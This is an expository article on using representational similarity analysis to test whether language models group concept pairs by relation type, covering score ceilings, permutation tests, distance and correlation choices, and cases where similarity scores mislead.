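# Representational similarity analysis as a test of whether language models organise concepts by relation type

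## What it means for a model to organise concepts by relation type

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a method for studying what a system represents by measuring the distances among its internal states. Researchers have used it to test whether language models organise concepts by relation type. For example, a wheel is part of a car and a petal is part of a flower, so a model that organises concepts this way should have similar internal states for the pair *wheel* and *car* and the pair *petal* and *flower*. The published answers appear to conflict. In *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent*, Gawin (2025) found that BERT, an early language model, grouped concept pairs by relation type only after further training on relation labels. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) found relational structure in larger, newer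 models without such training.

A relation type is the kind of link between two concepts, whatever the concepts are. Taxonomic relations place a concept in a category (a dog is an animal). Part-whole (mereological) relations join a component to the thing it belongs to (a wheel is part of a car), and functional relations connect a thing with what it does or causes (a stove is used for cooking). Gawin works with these three, and antonymy (hot, cold) is another common type. Researchers can divide relations more or less finely. One benchmark from 2012 distinguishes 79, including one for a collective noun and one of its members, such as *clothing* and *shirt*. A model might sort pairs by relation at one level of detail but not at another.

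Much of the interest comes from cognitive science. In her 1983 structure-mapping theory, on which Gawin draws, Dedre Gentner proposed that people reason by analogy because they abstract the type of a relation from the particular things it connects. A model that did something similar would treat wheel–car and petal–flower as instances of the same type of relation, even though cars and flowers have little in common.

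### What a language model computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the work of one layer as

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

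Here $h_i^l$ is the hidden state, or vector, for token $i$ after layer $l$. The attention part of the layer contributes $a_i^l$, and a feed-forward network that handles each token separately contributes $f_i^l$. Each layer adds these contributions to the vector it receives, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), each head learns a specialised kind of retrieval from the residual streams of earlier tokens. In BERT, heads also draw on later tokens. The vector for *charged* therefore differs between "the bull charged the man" and "the prosecutor charged the man". A representation, or embedding, is the vector that a model computes for an input at a given layer or component.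 *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses separate symbols for the residual stream at each layer and for the output of a single component, and researchers have to choose which of these vectors to measure.

Models acquire their weights, the numbers that determine these computations, in pretraining on large amounts of text. GPT-style models learn to predict the next token. BERT learned to fill in hidden words and to judge whether one sentence follows another. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower task or on other data, which changes the weights and therefore the vectors. A model is called frozen when researchers examine its vectors without changing its weights.

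Every BERT input begins with a marker, the [CLS] token, whose final vector is used to classify the whole input. The marker has no meaning of its own, so differences between [CLS] vectors must come from the rest of the input. In pretraining, BERT uses this vector directly to predict whether one sentence follows another. That task does not reward the model for sorting isolated pairs of nouns by relation type.

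The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Subtracting it from 1 gives cosine distance.

Researchers in this area also regularly use probes, steering and activation patching. A probe is a small classifier trained on frozen representations to predict a label, such as the relation type. Steering adds a vector to the model's internal state during generation to test whether the output changes as predicted. Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another to test whether the output changes accordingly. Because steering and patching alter the computation, they can provide evidence that the model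 uses a pattern, whereas probes and RSA only show that the pattern is present in the vectors.

### What the vectors stand for

The claim that a model organises concepts by relation type leaves open which vectors should show the organisation. Studies have measured four different things.

The simplest item to compare is a single word. But the vector for *wheel* doesn't belong to any one relation type, because a wheel is part of a car, a kind of machine component and a thing for steering. A study of single words can only compare where their vectors lie relative to one another.

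Giving the model both words as one input avoids this problem. Gawin gives BERT two concepts with a separator between them and uses the [CLS] vector to represent the pair, so the experimenter can test directly whether part-whole pairs have similar vectors. But the vector also reflects other features of the input, so (wheel, car) may resemble (car, vehicle) only because both concern cars.

Subtracting one word's vector from another's cancels whatever the two vectors have equally in common. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) proposed that all pairs in the same relation differ by roughly the same vector, so that *king* minus *man* plus *woman* lands very close to *queen*. Cowley and colleagues also work with differences, which they call moves, such as the move from *icy water* to *boiling water* or from 1 °C to 100 °C.

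No single non-zero offset can represent a symmetric relation such as antonymy in both orders, because the difference from *hot* to *cold* points in exactly the opposite direction to the difference from *cold* to *hot*. Researchers therefore have to choose an order for the pairs, as Cowley and colleagues do when they order every temperature pair from colder to warmer.

The last object is a whole prompt that shows examples of a relation, for instance several pairs of antonyms followed by a word without its partner. Researchers take a vector at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. This vector may reflect the task (give the opposite) more than any particular pair of concepts. If the vectors group by relation, that is evidence about how the model carries out a relation, and only indirectly about how it arranges concepts.

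These are different vectors, so a negative result for one does not rule out a positive result for another, even in the same model.

### Three senses of "organised"

The word "organised" has at least three meanings in these studies. Relation type can be *readable*, meaning that a probe can recover it from the vectors. The vectors can be *clustered*, meaning that items with the same relation type lie closer together than items with different types. Or two domains can have a *shared arrangement*, meaning that the positions of one domain's members relative to each other are similar to those in the other domain.

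Readability is a weaker condition than clustering. Suppose the vector for a word pair has one coordinate for relation type, +1 for part-whole and −1 for taxonomic. The remaining coordinates form a topic vector of length 10, and the topic vectors for unrelated topics are at right angles. A probe that uses only the relation coordinate classifies every pair correctly. But the cosine similarity between (wheel, car) and (petal, flower), which are both part-whole, is 0.01, while the similarity between (wheel, car) and the taxonomic pair (dog, animal) is −0.01. The similarity between (wheel, car) and (car, vehicle), which share a topic but not a relation type, is 0.98. In a real model, small irregularities in how topics overlap would easily obscure a gap of 0.02.

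Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, draw ten hypothetical arrangements of items, eight of which have two distinguishable classes. In one of these eight, all the items form a single cloud divided by a straight boundary. In another, each class forms its own cluster. In a third, the classes lie along parallel lines, and each item is matched to a partner across the boundary. A linear probe would succeed on all three, so its success would not show which of them a model uses.

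The gap between the two senses also appears in trained networks. Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, trained a small network to work out the value of arithmetic expressions such as ((6+2)−(3+7)) and measured how well its vectors reflected the depth of each expression's syntax tree, which is roughly how deeply its brackets nest. A regression model, which works like a probe for numerical targets, predicted the depth with a correlation of 0.70. The RSA score, which compares the distances between vectors with the differences in depth, was 0.05. The vectors encoded depth, but depth had almost no effect on which expressions were close together. The regression predicted depth even better from an untrained network with random weights, with a correlation of 0.80, so a successful probe does not by itself show that the model has learned anything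 about the property.

Gawin treats readability as a sign of *performance* and clustering as a sign of *competence*, following the distinction in linguistics between using a language correctly and having its rules represented. Kriegeskorte and Kievit give this view some support, observing that when items cluster, later stages of processing can easily group them and ignore their differences, which helps generalisation. But an attention head begins by multiplying each vector by learned matrices, which can in principle pick out one direction and discard the rest. A relation that is readable along a single direction could therefore be as useful to the model as one that produces visible clusters. The experiment's assumption that clustering is the right test of competence is therefore debatable.

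To test for shared arrangement, Cowley and colleagues compare words for states of water with numerical temperatures. They ask whether moves that resemble each other within the water domain have counterparts that resemble each other within the temperature domain. This can be true even if *boiling water* is not near 100 °C and the moves in the two domains point in different directions, just as two street plans can match when one is rotated. In fact, corresponding moves in the two domains are nearly at right angles.

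The constant offsets of Mikolov and colleagues are a special case of shared arrangement with much stricter requirements. If *queen* − *king* equals *woman* − *man*, then *queen* − *woman* equals *king* − *man*. The royal pair is therefore an exact copy of the ordinary pair, shifted but not rotated, and the step from *king* to *queen* points in the same direction as the step from *man* to *woman*. Shared arrangement alone requires only the matching pattern. It concerns relations between the members of a domain, and a model could have it without grouping part-whole pairs separately from taxonomic ones, so the results of Cowley and colleagues do not directly contradict Gawin's.

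### Origins of the approach

In 1970, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman named the idea of a shared arrangement *second-order isomorphism*. They argued that the relations among mental representations correspond to the relations among the objects they represent, and that a representation need not resemble its object. The representation of a square, for example, need not be square, but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash.

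Neuroscientists turned this into a working method because they wanted to test computational models against brain recordings but usually did not know which model unit corresponded to which neuron or small volume of a brain scan. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed a method that does not require matching units. For each system, the researcher tabulates how dissimilar the responses to each pair of stimuli are, and then compares the tables. This also allows comparisons between two brains, two species, or two networks whose vectors have different lengths. In 2000, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell had already published a method for assessing representational similarity in neural systems, which Gawin cites alongside the neuroscience work.

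Research on word vectors also found relational structure. Mikolov and colleagues trained a recurrent network, an older design than today's models, to predict words in 320 million words of broadcast news. They then tested its vectors on 8,000 grammatical analogies of the form *year* is to *years* as *law* is to what. Adding and subtracting vectors gave the right word almost 40% of the time, while guessing would be right far less than 1% of the time. For relations of meaning, they used the benchmark with 79 relation types, which requires a system to rank word pairs by how well they exemplify a relation. The average rank correlation was 0.275, higher than the best earlier system's 0.230 but still modest. This suggests that constant offsets captured only part of what distinguishes one semantic relation from another.

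Researchers began using RSA to analyse language models around 2019. Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues applied it to language models and brains in *Blackbox meets blackbox* (2019). Chrupała and Alishahi used it to compare sentence vectors with grammatical trees. On about 2,000 English sentences, the best layer of BERT reached a correlation of 0.32 with a fairly lenient measure of tree similarity. An untrained copy of BERT reached 0.14 and simple word counts reached 0.18, so a good part of the raw score did not depend on what BERT had learned.

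Lepori and McCoy (2020), in *Picking BERT's Brain*, addressed that difficulty by comparing competing hypotheses. They took BERT's vectors for the verb in sentences such as "The doctors by the cars are ugly" and tested which noun those vectors reflected more. The distances between the vectors correlated at 0.524 with a hypothesis built from the verb and its subject (*doctors*), at 0.478 with one built from the verb and the nearer noun (*cars*), and at 0.440 with one that used a random noun absent from the sentence. They interpret only the differences between these scores. Each hypothesis leaves out most of what a vector encodes, so they did not expect any of the scores to be high.

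Both of these studies examined grammatical relations between the words of a sentence. Gawin's study applied the method to relations between concepts, but it did not compare its hypothesis, that pairs of the same relation type lie close together, with a rival hypothesis.

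## How representational similarity analysis produces a score

RSA reduces a large table of distances to one number, and several decisions affect what that number means. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, separates two of these decisions, the choice of an inner function to compare items and the choice of an outer function to compare the resulting tables. In tests of relation type, one of the two tables comes from a hypothesis.

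### From concept pairs to a correlation

The researcher starts with *n* items, here concept pairs whose relation types are known. Each pair goes through the model in the same format, and the researcher takes its vector from the same layer and position every time. The next step is to calculate 1 minus the cosine similarity for every two vectors, which fills the dissimilarity matrix. The matrix is symmetric, so the upper triangle contains everything of interest. It holds

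$$M = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

distances. The hypothesis matrix has the same rows and columns, with 0 where two items share a relation type and 1 where they do not. The RSA score is the correlation between the two upper triangles. The diagonal has to stay out of the calculation. Every item is at distance 0 from itself in both matrices, so those entries would raise the score whatever the model had learned.

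This example uses six concept pairs, two for each relation type. The taxonomic pairs are (dog, animal) and (rose, flower), the part-whole pairs are (wheel, car) and (petal, flower), and the functional pairs are (stove, cooking) and (knife, cutting). Comparing each pair with every other gives 15 distances, 3 of which are between pairs of the same relation type. The cosine distances below are invented for illustration, with those 3 in bold.

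| | rose, flower | wheel, car | petal, flower | stove, cooking | knife, cutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, animal | **0.18** | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| rose, flower | | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| wheel, car | | | **0.15** | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| petal, flower | | | | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| stove, cooking | | | | | **0.11** |

Spearman's rho is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two lists of ranks. The three within-relation distances rank 2nd, 4th and 6th from smallest to largest, an average of 4, and the other twelve average 9. In the hypothesis matrix, the three zeros tie for the first three places, so each receives rank 2, and the twelve ones each receive rank 9.5. The correlation between the two lists is 0.46. The smallest distance in the table, 0.08, lowers the score because it is between (rose, flower) and (petal, flower), which share a topic but not a relation type.

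### The ceiling on the score

If the three within-relation distances had been the three smallest, the ranks would have fit the hypothesis as well as possible, yet rho would have been 0.69. It can't reach 1 because the distances have 15 different ranks and the hypothesis has only two.

The ceiling follows from the definition of a correlation. Let *w* be the number of within-relation distances and *p* = *w*/*M* their share of the total. Write $\bar r_W$ for the average rank of the within-relation distances and $\bar r_B$ for the average rank of the rest. When one of two variables takes only two values, their correlation is the difference between the two group means, multiplied by the standard deviation of the two-valued variable and divided by that of the other. The ranks 1 to *M* have variance $(M^2-1)/12$, so

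$$\rho = (\bar r_B - \bar r_W)\,\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{(M^2-1)/12}}$$

The difference between the averages is greatest when the within-relation distances occupy ranks 1 to *w*. The averages are then $(w+1)/2$ and $(w+M+1)/2$, which differ by $M/2$. Substituting this gives

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}\;\frac{M}{\sqrt{M^2-1}} \approx \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

The last factor is already 1.002 when *M* is 15, so only *p* matters in practice.

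With many items in equal classes, *p* is close to 1 divided by the number of classes. The ceiling is then about 0.82 for three relation types and about 0.61 for seven. It would be 0.19 for the 79 relation types in the 2012 benchmark if they were equally represented. The six-pair example also has three types, but each item shares its type with only one of the five others, so *p* is 0.2 and the ceiling falls to 0.69. The highest possible ceiling is 0.87, when *p* is one half. For Gawin's score of 0.77 for BERT after training on relation labels, the ceiling is therefore about 0.82, if the three classes are equally large.

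Dividing a score by its ceiling makes studies with different numbers of relation types easier to compare. In the example, 0.46 divided by 0.69 is 0.67. This ratio is the probability that a randomly chosen within-relation distance is smaller than a randomly chosen between-relation distance, minus the probability that it is larger. In the example, the within-relation distance is smaller in 30 of the 36 possible combinations and larger in the other 6, so the ratio is (30 − 6)/36, or 0.67.

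Neuroscientists use the term *noise ceiling* for a different limit. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) define it as the correlation the true model would be expected to reach given the noise in the data, and they estimate it from how well people's dissimilarity matrices agree. A frozen language model normally computes the same vectors from the same input, so this noise is absent, but the limit from a two-valued hypothesis still applies.

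### Testing the score against chance

A dataset of 3,600 items yields 6,478,200 distances, but each item's vector is used in 3,599 of them, so one unusual vector shifts thousands of distances together. A textbook test of a correlation assumes that the distances are independent. Under that assumption, the standard error of a correlation near zero would be about 0.0004, and a rho of 0.001 would be significant at the 5% level. With three equal classes, a rho of 0.001 means that a within-relation distance is smaller than a between-relation distance only 50.06% of the time.

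The remedy is to shuffle the relation labels among the items, rebuild the hypothesis matrix and calculate the score again. This moves whole rows and columns together, so it breaks the connection between the vectors and the labels without changing the distances among the vectors. Shuffling individual cells of the matrix would break up the dependence among distances and usually make the null distribution too narrow. Statisticians call the item-level version a Mantel test. PRIMER-e, which makes statistical software for ecologists, traces such tests to Mantel's 1967 work in epidemiology. If *t* of *T* random shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is (*t* + 1)/(*T* + 1).

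Six items can be ordered in 720 ways, but many of these orderings produce the same hypothesis matrix, because swapping two items of the same type or swapping two whole types changes nothing. Only 15 distinct groupings remain, so even a perfect score would have a p-value of 1/15, or 0.067. In the example, one other grouping scores higher than the real one, at 0.54 against 0.46. It puts the two flower pairs together, the two kitchen pairs together and the two remaining pairs together. The p-value is therefore 2/15, or 0.13. A third pair for each relation type would raise the number of groupings to 280. Nili and colleagues' toolbox requires at least 20 items for this test.

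Under a 0/1 hypothesis, the shuffled values of rho average exactly zero. In other designs, such as some comparisons between distant domains, the permutation null can be centred well above zero, so researchers need to calculate it rather than assume a mean of zero.

A significant result shows only that the labels are somewhat related to the distances. Nili and colleagues consider this a very low bar for explaining a brain region, because many hypotheses will account for some of the variation in its responses. They recommend comparing several hypotheses. Likewise, in a language model, groupings by topic and by relation type could both pass the test.

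A test of whether one hypothesis beats another needs a null in which both fit equally well. Shuffling labels is the wrong test because it simulates a null in which neither hypothesis is related to the distances. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) use a bootstrap instead. They draw a new set of items from the original set, with some items repeated and others missing, and recalculate the difference between the hypotheses' scores. They leave out the distance between an item and its own copy, which is always zero and would improve every hypothesis's score. The spread of the differences over many draws estimates how much the result would change with a different sample of items, which are concept pairs in a study of relation types.

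Lepori and McCoy took a simpler approach to BERT. They drew 100 samples of 200 sentences each and used a sign test to check whether the same hypothesis consistently scored higher. One of their corpora contained only 1,863 sentences, so each sentence appeared in about 11 samples on average. The 100 comparisons were not independent, so their p-values below 0.001 probably overstate the evidence that the result would hold for new sentences.

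### Choosing a distance

Cosine distance ignores the lengths of vectors, while Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between them, does not. The choice of distance can therefore change which items are nearest to each other. For example, (3, 0) is nearer than (1, 1) to the vector (1, 0) by cosine distance (0 against 0.29), but (1, 1) is nearer by Euclidean distance (1 against 2). If a researcher first scales every vector to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, so Spearman's rho is the same for both.

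The choice of distance measure may matter little. In *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) compared word vectors from two language models with hypotheses about meaning and grammar. They measured distance with a rank correlation between the coordinates of two vectors, which limits the influence of a few very large coordinates. They repeated the experiments on meaning with cosine and Euclidean distance and got nearly identical results. But they studied the vectors that a model assigns to single words before its first layer and after its last, and vectors for concept pairs from the middle of a model could behave differently.

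Neuroscientists often adjust distances for noise. The squared Mahalanobis distance between two vectors *u* and *v* is

$$d(u,v) = (u-v)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (u-v)$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the measurements vary when the stimulus stays the same. Differences along noisy directions count for less. Noise also tends to push measured distances upward, because random errors rarely cancel in a space with many dimensions. van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025), in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, show that this can change even the order of the distances if some items are noisier than others. Cross-validated distances avoid the problem by multiplying the difference between two items in one set of measurements by the difference in an independent set, so that random errors cancel on average.

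A language model's vectors have no measurement noise, but a researcher could present each concept pair in several sentence templates and treat the variation among templates as noise. The adjusted distance would then give less weight to directions that depend mainly on wording. The researcher could go further and treat variation among topics as noise. In a model with a small relation coordinate and a large topic vector, this could reveal relational structure that cosine distance hides. But it would come close to training a probe, since the researcher would be using the relation labels to decide how to weight the directions.

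### Choosing a correlation

Pearson's correlation uses the sizes of the distances. With a 0/1 hypothesis, it reaches 1 only if all the within-relation distances are equal and all the between-relation distances are equal. This is a stricter condition than clustering. Rank correlations use only the order of the distances, which suits a hypothesis that predicts which distances are smaller but not by how much.

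Kendall's tau-a is the number of pairs of distances that the model and the hypothesis rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, including those tied in the hypothesis. In the example this is (30 − 6)/105, or 0.23. Spearman's rho adjusts for the reduced spread of a hypothesis with many ties, which gives such hypotheses an advantage over more detailed ones. Nili and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated brain data for 92 images, where they knew the true structure. Two hypotheses that only sorted the images into categories scored significantly higher than the true structure under Spearman's rho, but the true structure scored significantly higher than every rival under tau-a.

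Tau-a is slow to compute for large matrices. Van den Bosch and colleagues now recommend rho-a, the average Spearman's rho when ties are broken at random. For a 0/1 hypothesis and many items, the ceiling is 3*p*(1 − *p*) for rho-a, which is the square of the ceiling on Spearman's rho, and 2*p*(1 − *p*) for tau-a. With three equal classes, these ceilings are 0.67 and 0.44. A low raw score may therefore partly reflect the choice of correlation. In the six-pair example, all three measures give 0.67 once each score is divided by its ceiling.

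The choice among these rank correlations therefore changes only the scale of the scores when a researcher applies the same 0/1 hypothesis to several layers or models. It matters more when the relation hypothesis is compared with a graded one, such as human ratings of similarity, because Spearman's rho then favours the relation hypothesis. Researchers can also make the relation hypothesis more detailed. In one of their tests on grammar, Papadimitriou and Prince set the predicted distance to 0 for two words that shared both a part of speech and a dictionary tag, 0.25 for words that shared only the part of speech and 0.5 for words that shared only the tag. A similar matrix could place part-whole relations closer to taxonomic ones than to functional ones, if a theory predicted that.

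### Controlling for other kinds of similarity

The six-pair example has an obvious rival explanation, which is that the vectors reflect topic. Partial correlation addresses this with a control matrix *C*, which here contains 0 for two items on the same topic and 1 otherwise. If *D* is the model's dissimilarity matrix and *H* the hypothesis matrix, the partial correlation is

$$\rho_{DH\cdot C} = \frac{\rho_{DH} - \rho_{DC}\,\rho_{HC}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{DC}^2)(1-\rho_{HC}^2)}}$$

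Only the two flower pairs and the two kitchen pairs share a topic. The distances correlate at 0.59 with the topic matrix, which correlates at 0.29 with the relation matrix because the two kitchen pairs are also the two functional pairs. Controlling for topic gives a partial correlation of 0.37 for relation type, down from 0.46, so topic explains part of the original score but not all of it. A researcher could also build control matrices for word frequency, word length and shared words. The adjustment removes only what the control matrix captures, so a crude division into topics leaves finer similarities in place.

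Van den Bosch and colleagues also describe predicting the distances from a weighted sum of several matrices. This suits squared Euclidean distances, which add up across perpendicular directions. The researcher fits the weights on some items and tests the prediction on others, because a prediction with adjustable weights looks more accurate than it is on the data used to fit it.

Selecting items carefully can do more than either adjustment. *Analysis of similarities (ANOSIM) for 2-way layouts using a generalised ANOSIM statistic* (Somerfield, Clarke and Gorley, 2021) describes how ecologists separate two influences, such as tidal height and location. They compare tidal heights within each location, average the results and shuffle labels only within locations. A study of relation types could likewise compare them within each topic, so that every comparison holds the topic constant. It would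 need at least two pairs of every relation type for each topic, such as (wheel, car) and (engine, car) as the part-whole pairs for cars.

### Centred kernel alignment and ANOSIM

Machine-learning researchers often compare networks with centred kernel alignment (CKA). In its linear form, CKA starts from a matrix *K* of inner products, $K_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j$, whereas RSA starts from distances. CKA centres the matrix so that every row and column sums to zero, does the same for the second system, and takes the cosine similarity of the two centred matrices.

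Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, shows that the methods are closer than they look. The squared Euclidean distance between two items is

$$D_{ij} = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$$

The first two terms are constant along a row or a column, so centring removes them. This leaves the centred inner-product matrix multiplied by −2, and the −2 cancels in the comparison. Linear CKA is therefore identical to RSA with squared Euclidean distances, centred matrices and cosine comparison. Without centring, cosine comparison gives scores that are too high. In Williams's example of three points in a plane, the uncentred score is always at least 1/3, however different the two arrangements are.

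The usual RSA on language models, with cosine distance and Spearman's rho, can give different results from CKA. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared how different people's brains responded to the same scenes. Across brain regions, RSA scores based on Pearson's and Spearman's correlations had a correlation of 0.99. Pearson-based RSA and CKA correlated at 0.91, and CKA gave relatively more weight to a higher visual region and less to early visual areas. These comparisons involved two sets of measured distances, so they provide little evidence about a 0/1 hypothesis, where ties make the choice of correlation more important.

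*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that CKA estimates can also be biased when researchers record only some of a system's units. This is a serious problem for brain recordings but matters less for language models, where researchers can read every coordinate of a vector.

Ecologists have a test that is almost the same as RSA with a 0/1 hypothesis. Analysis of similarities (ANOSIM) tests whether samples from the same site have more similar communities of species than samples from different sites. With sites replaced by relation types and communities by vectors, the question is Gawin's. Its statistic is

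$$R = \frac{\bar r_B - \bar r_W}{M/2}$$

The denominator is the largest possible difference between the average ranks, so *R* equals 1 when every within-group distance is smaller than every between-group distance. A formula in PRIMER-e's *6.10 ANOSIM for ordered factors* converts *R* to Spearman's rho and implies that *R* is rho divided by the ceiling derived above. The two statistics have identical p-values because both tests shuffle the labels in the same way.

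ANOSIM gives RSA a scale that does not depend on the number of relation types. According to *Multivariate analyses in microbial ecology*, ecologists commonly read values above 0.75 as well separated, above 0.5 as separated but overlapping, and below 0.25 as barely separable. The six-pair example, at 0.67, would count as separated but overlapping, but with so few items its p-value is 0.13, which does not rule out chance. According to the same review, the test can also produce falsely significant results when some groups are much more spread out than others. For instance, if part-whole pairs formed a tight cluster inside a wide scatter of functional pairs, the difference in spread could produce a significant result even though the two groups had the same centre.

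## Proofs and simulations of when a similarity score misleads

A probe can read a relation perfectly even when that relation barely affects the RSA score, because a distance adds up differences over every coordinate. The score can also be misleadingly high because of a property that merely correlates with relation type.

### A readable relation with a score near zero

Suppose that a model's vectors have 768 coordinates, as in the standard version of BERT, and that the concept pairs fall into three equally common relation types. Three coordinates represent the relation type as a one-hot code, in which the coordinate for the pair's own type is 1 and the other two are 0. The other 765 coordinates represent everything else about the input, such as its topic. They vary independently of relation type and of one another, each with a variance of 1. A classifier that uses only the three relation coordinates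 classifies every pair correctly.

Two independent values with variance 1 have an average squared difference of 2, so the 765 unrelated coordinates add 1,530 to the squared Euclidean distance between two items. The relation coordinates add nothing if the items share a relation type. If they don't, two of the three coordinates differ by 1, which adds 2. Squared distances therefore average 1,530 within a relation and 1,532 between relations. If the unrelated coordinates follow a normal distribution, each squared difference has a variance of 8, and the standard deviation of the total is

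$$\sqrt{765 \times 8} \approx 78$$

The gap between the averages is about a fortieth of this. A within-relation distance is smaller than a between-relation distance only 50.7% of the time. Rho is about 0.012, against a ceiling of 0.82. With cosine distance, rho is about 0.017.

Whether such a score is significant depends on the number of items. With 3,600 items it would lie about 43 standard deviations above the mean of the permutation null, and with 90 items only about one. If the relation code were five times as large, the score would rise to about 0.28 and the classifier would still be perfect, although relation type would account for only 2% of the total variance.

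### Feature difficulty

In a trained network, the size of a feature's signal depends partly on how hard the feature was to learn. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, using networks trained to output several independent features of an input. In the simplest experiment, a four-layer network received 32 binary inputs and output two features. The easy one was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network computed both outputs from its last hidden layer in the same way, and it learned to get both right on every held-out example.

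*Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature nevertheless explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard feature only about 5%. For independent, balanced features like these, a Pearson-based RSA score on squared distances is roughly proportional to the share of variance a feature explains. A hypothesis matrix for the easy feature would therefore score about ten times as high as one for the hard feature.

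The network did use the weaker signal. The researchers took the average difference between hidden vectors with and without the hard feature and added it to the hidden layer. This flipped the network's answer about the hard feature without changing its answer about the easy one. Flipping the answer about the hard feature required a smaller change than flipping the answer about the easy one, because the vectors for the hard feature's two values were closer together.

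Part of the bias arose because the network learned the easy feature first. The gap narrowed when the researchers trained it on the hard feature beforehand. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways, which spreads the variance over different intermediate patterns. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, give the example of exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Two networks can compute it correctly and have dissimilarity matrices that correlate negatively.

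These biases can reverse the conclusions of an RSA comparison. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on different pairs of features and compared their dissimilarity matrices. Two networks that both computed odd-or-even features scored as less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features. The pattern was similar with Euclidean and cosine distance. In the 2025 follow-up, a network trained on both an easy and a hard task closely resembled one trained on the easy task alone, and looked very different from one trained on the hard task alone.

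Relation type may well be a hard feature in this sense, because whether one thing is part of another depends on both words of a pair, while the topic is often clear from either word alone. One of the 2024 experiments used images of three objects to test something comparable. The networks classified the colour, shape and texture of one object, and whether the other two matched in each property. At the final pooling layer, the single object's properties accounted for more variance than the relations between the other two, but this bias had mostly disappeared by the layer just before the output.

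The bias towards easy features is common but not universal. Some image networks represented shape most strongly even though they learned it last, and certain training settings slightly favoured the hard feature in small networks. All of these networks were trained to output every feature, whereas pretraining does not require a language model to name relation types. The experiments therefore show that a language model could have this bias, but not how large it would be.

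A different distance measure would not necessarily help. As Lampinen and colleagues point out in the follow-up, a measure that ignored variance would give noise as much weight as signal. In their simple network, all but two dimensions of the last hidden layer are irrelevant to its two answers. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) instead measures the distance between two emotions by how accurately a classifier separates a model's vectors for them. Such a measure can pick up a weak signal, but applied to relation types it would test whether they can be read from the vectors, leaving open whether they cluster.

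### The same function with different distances

A simple argument shows that a network's output does not determine its internal distances. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps. The hidden vector for an input $x$ is $h = W_1x$ and the output is $W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1) = W_2W_1$$

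so replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes every hidden vector from $h$ to $Qh$ and leaves every output the same. Distances between hidden vectors are guaranteed to survive only if $Q$ is a rotation or a reflection. In the 768-coordinate example, $Q$ could multiply the three relation coordinates by 5 while the next layer divides its weights on them by 5. The RSA score would rise from 0.012 to 0.28, and the network would compute exactly what it did before.

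Braun and colleagues then work out when RSA does reflect the function a network computes. They sort the sets of weights that solve a task perfectly into four classes. In the two less constrained classes, the hidden vectors can take almost any arrangement, and in one example the vectors for a set of items form the outline of an elephant. Of the other two classes, one has the smallest possible weights and the other has the smallest possible combination of hidden vectors and output weights. Within each of these two classes, the training data completely determine the similarities between items, so RSA gives stable results. But comparing a network from one class with a network from the other gives an imperfect match even when both compute the same function.

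Neither accuracy on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs forces a linear network into the constrained classes of solutions, but robustness to noise in the weights does. Similarly, Braun and colleagues rearranged the hidden vectors of a nonlinear handwritten-digit classifier into a picture of two elephants without changing how it classified any of the training images.

Training methods that favour small weights could push language models towards task-specific geometry, which would make RSA more informative about them. The theorems do not prove this for transformers, which have many nonlinear layers and rescale vectors between them.

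Symmetries among the stimuli can also allow equally useful codes to have different similarities. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) begins with four units that respond to directions around a circle and have preferred directions 90° apart. Rotating all four preferred directions by the same angle $\varphi$ leaves the code equally useful, because a linear readout can still recover every direction exactly. But the inner product between the response vectors for 0° and 90° is $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$, which varies between 0 and 0.5 as $\varphi$ goes from 0° to 90°.

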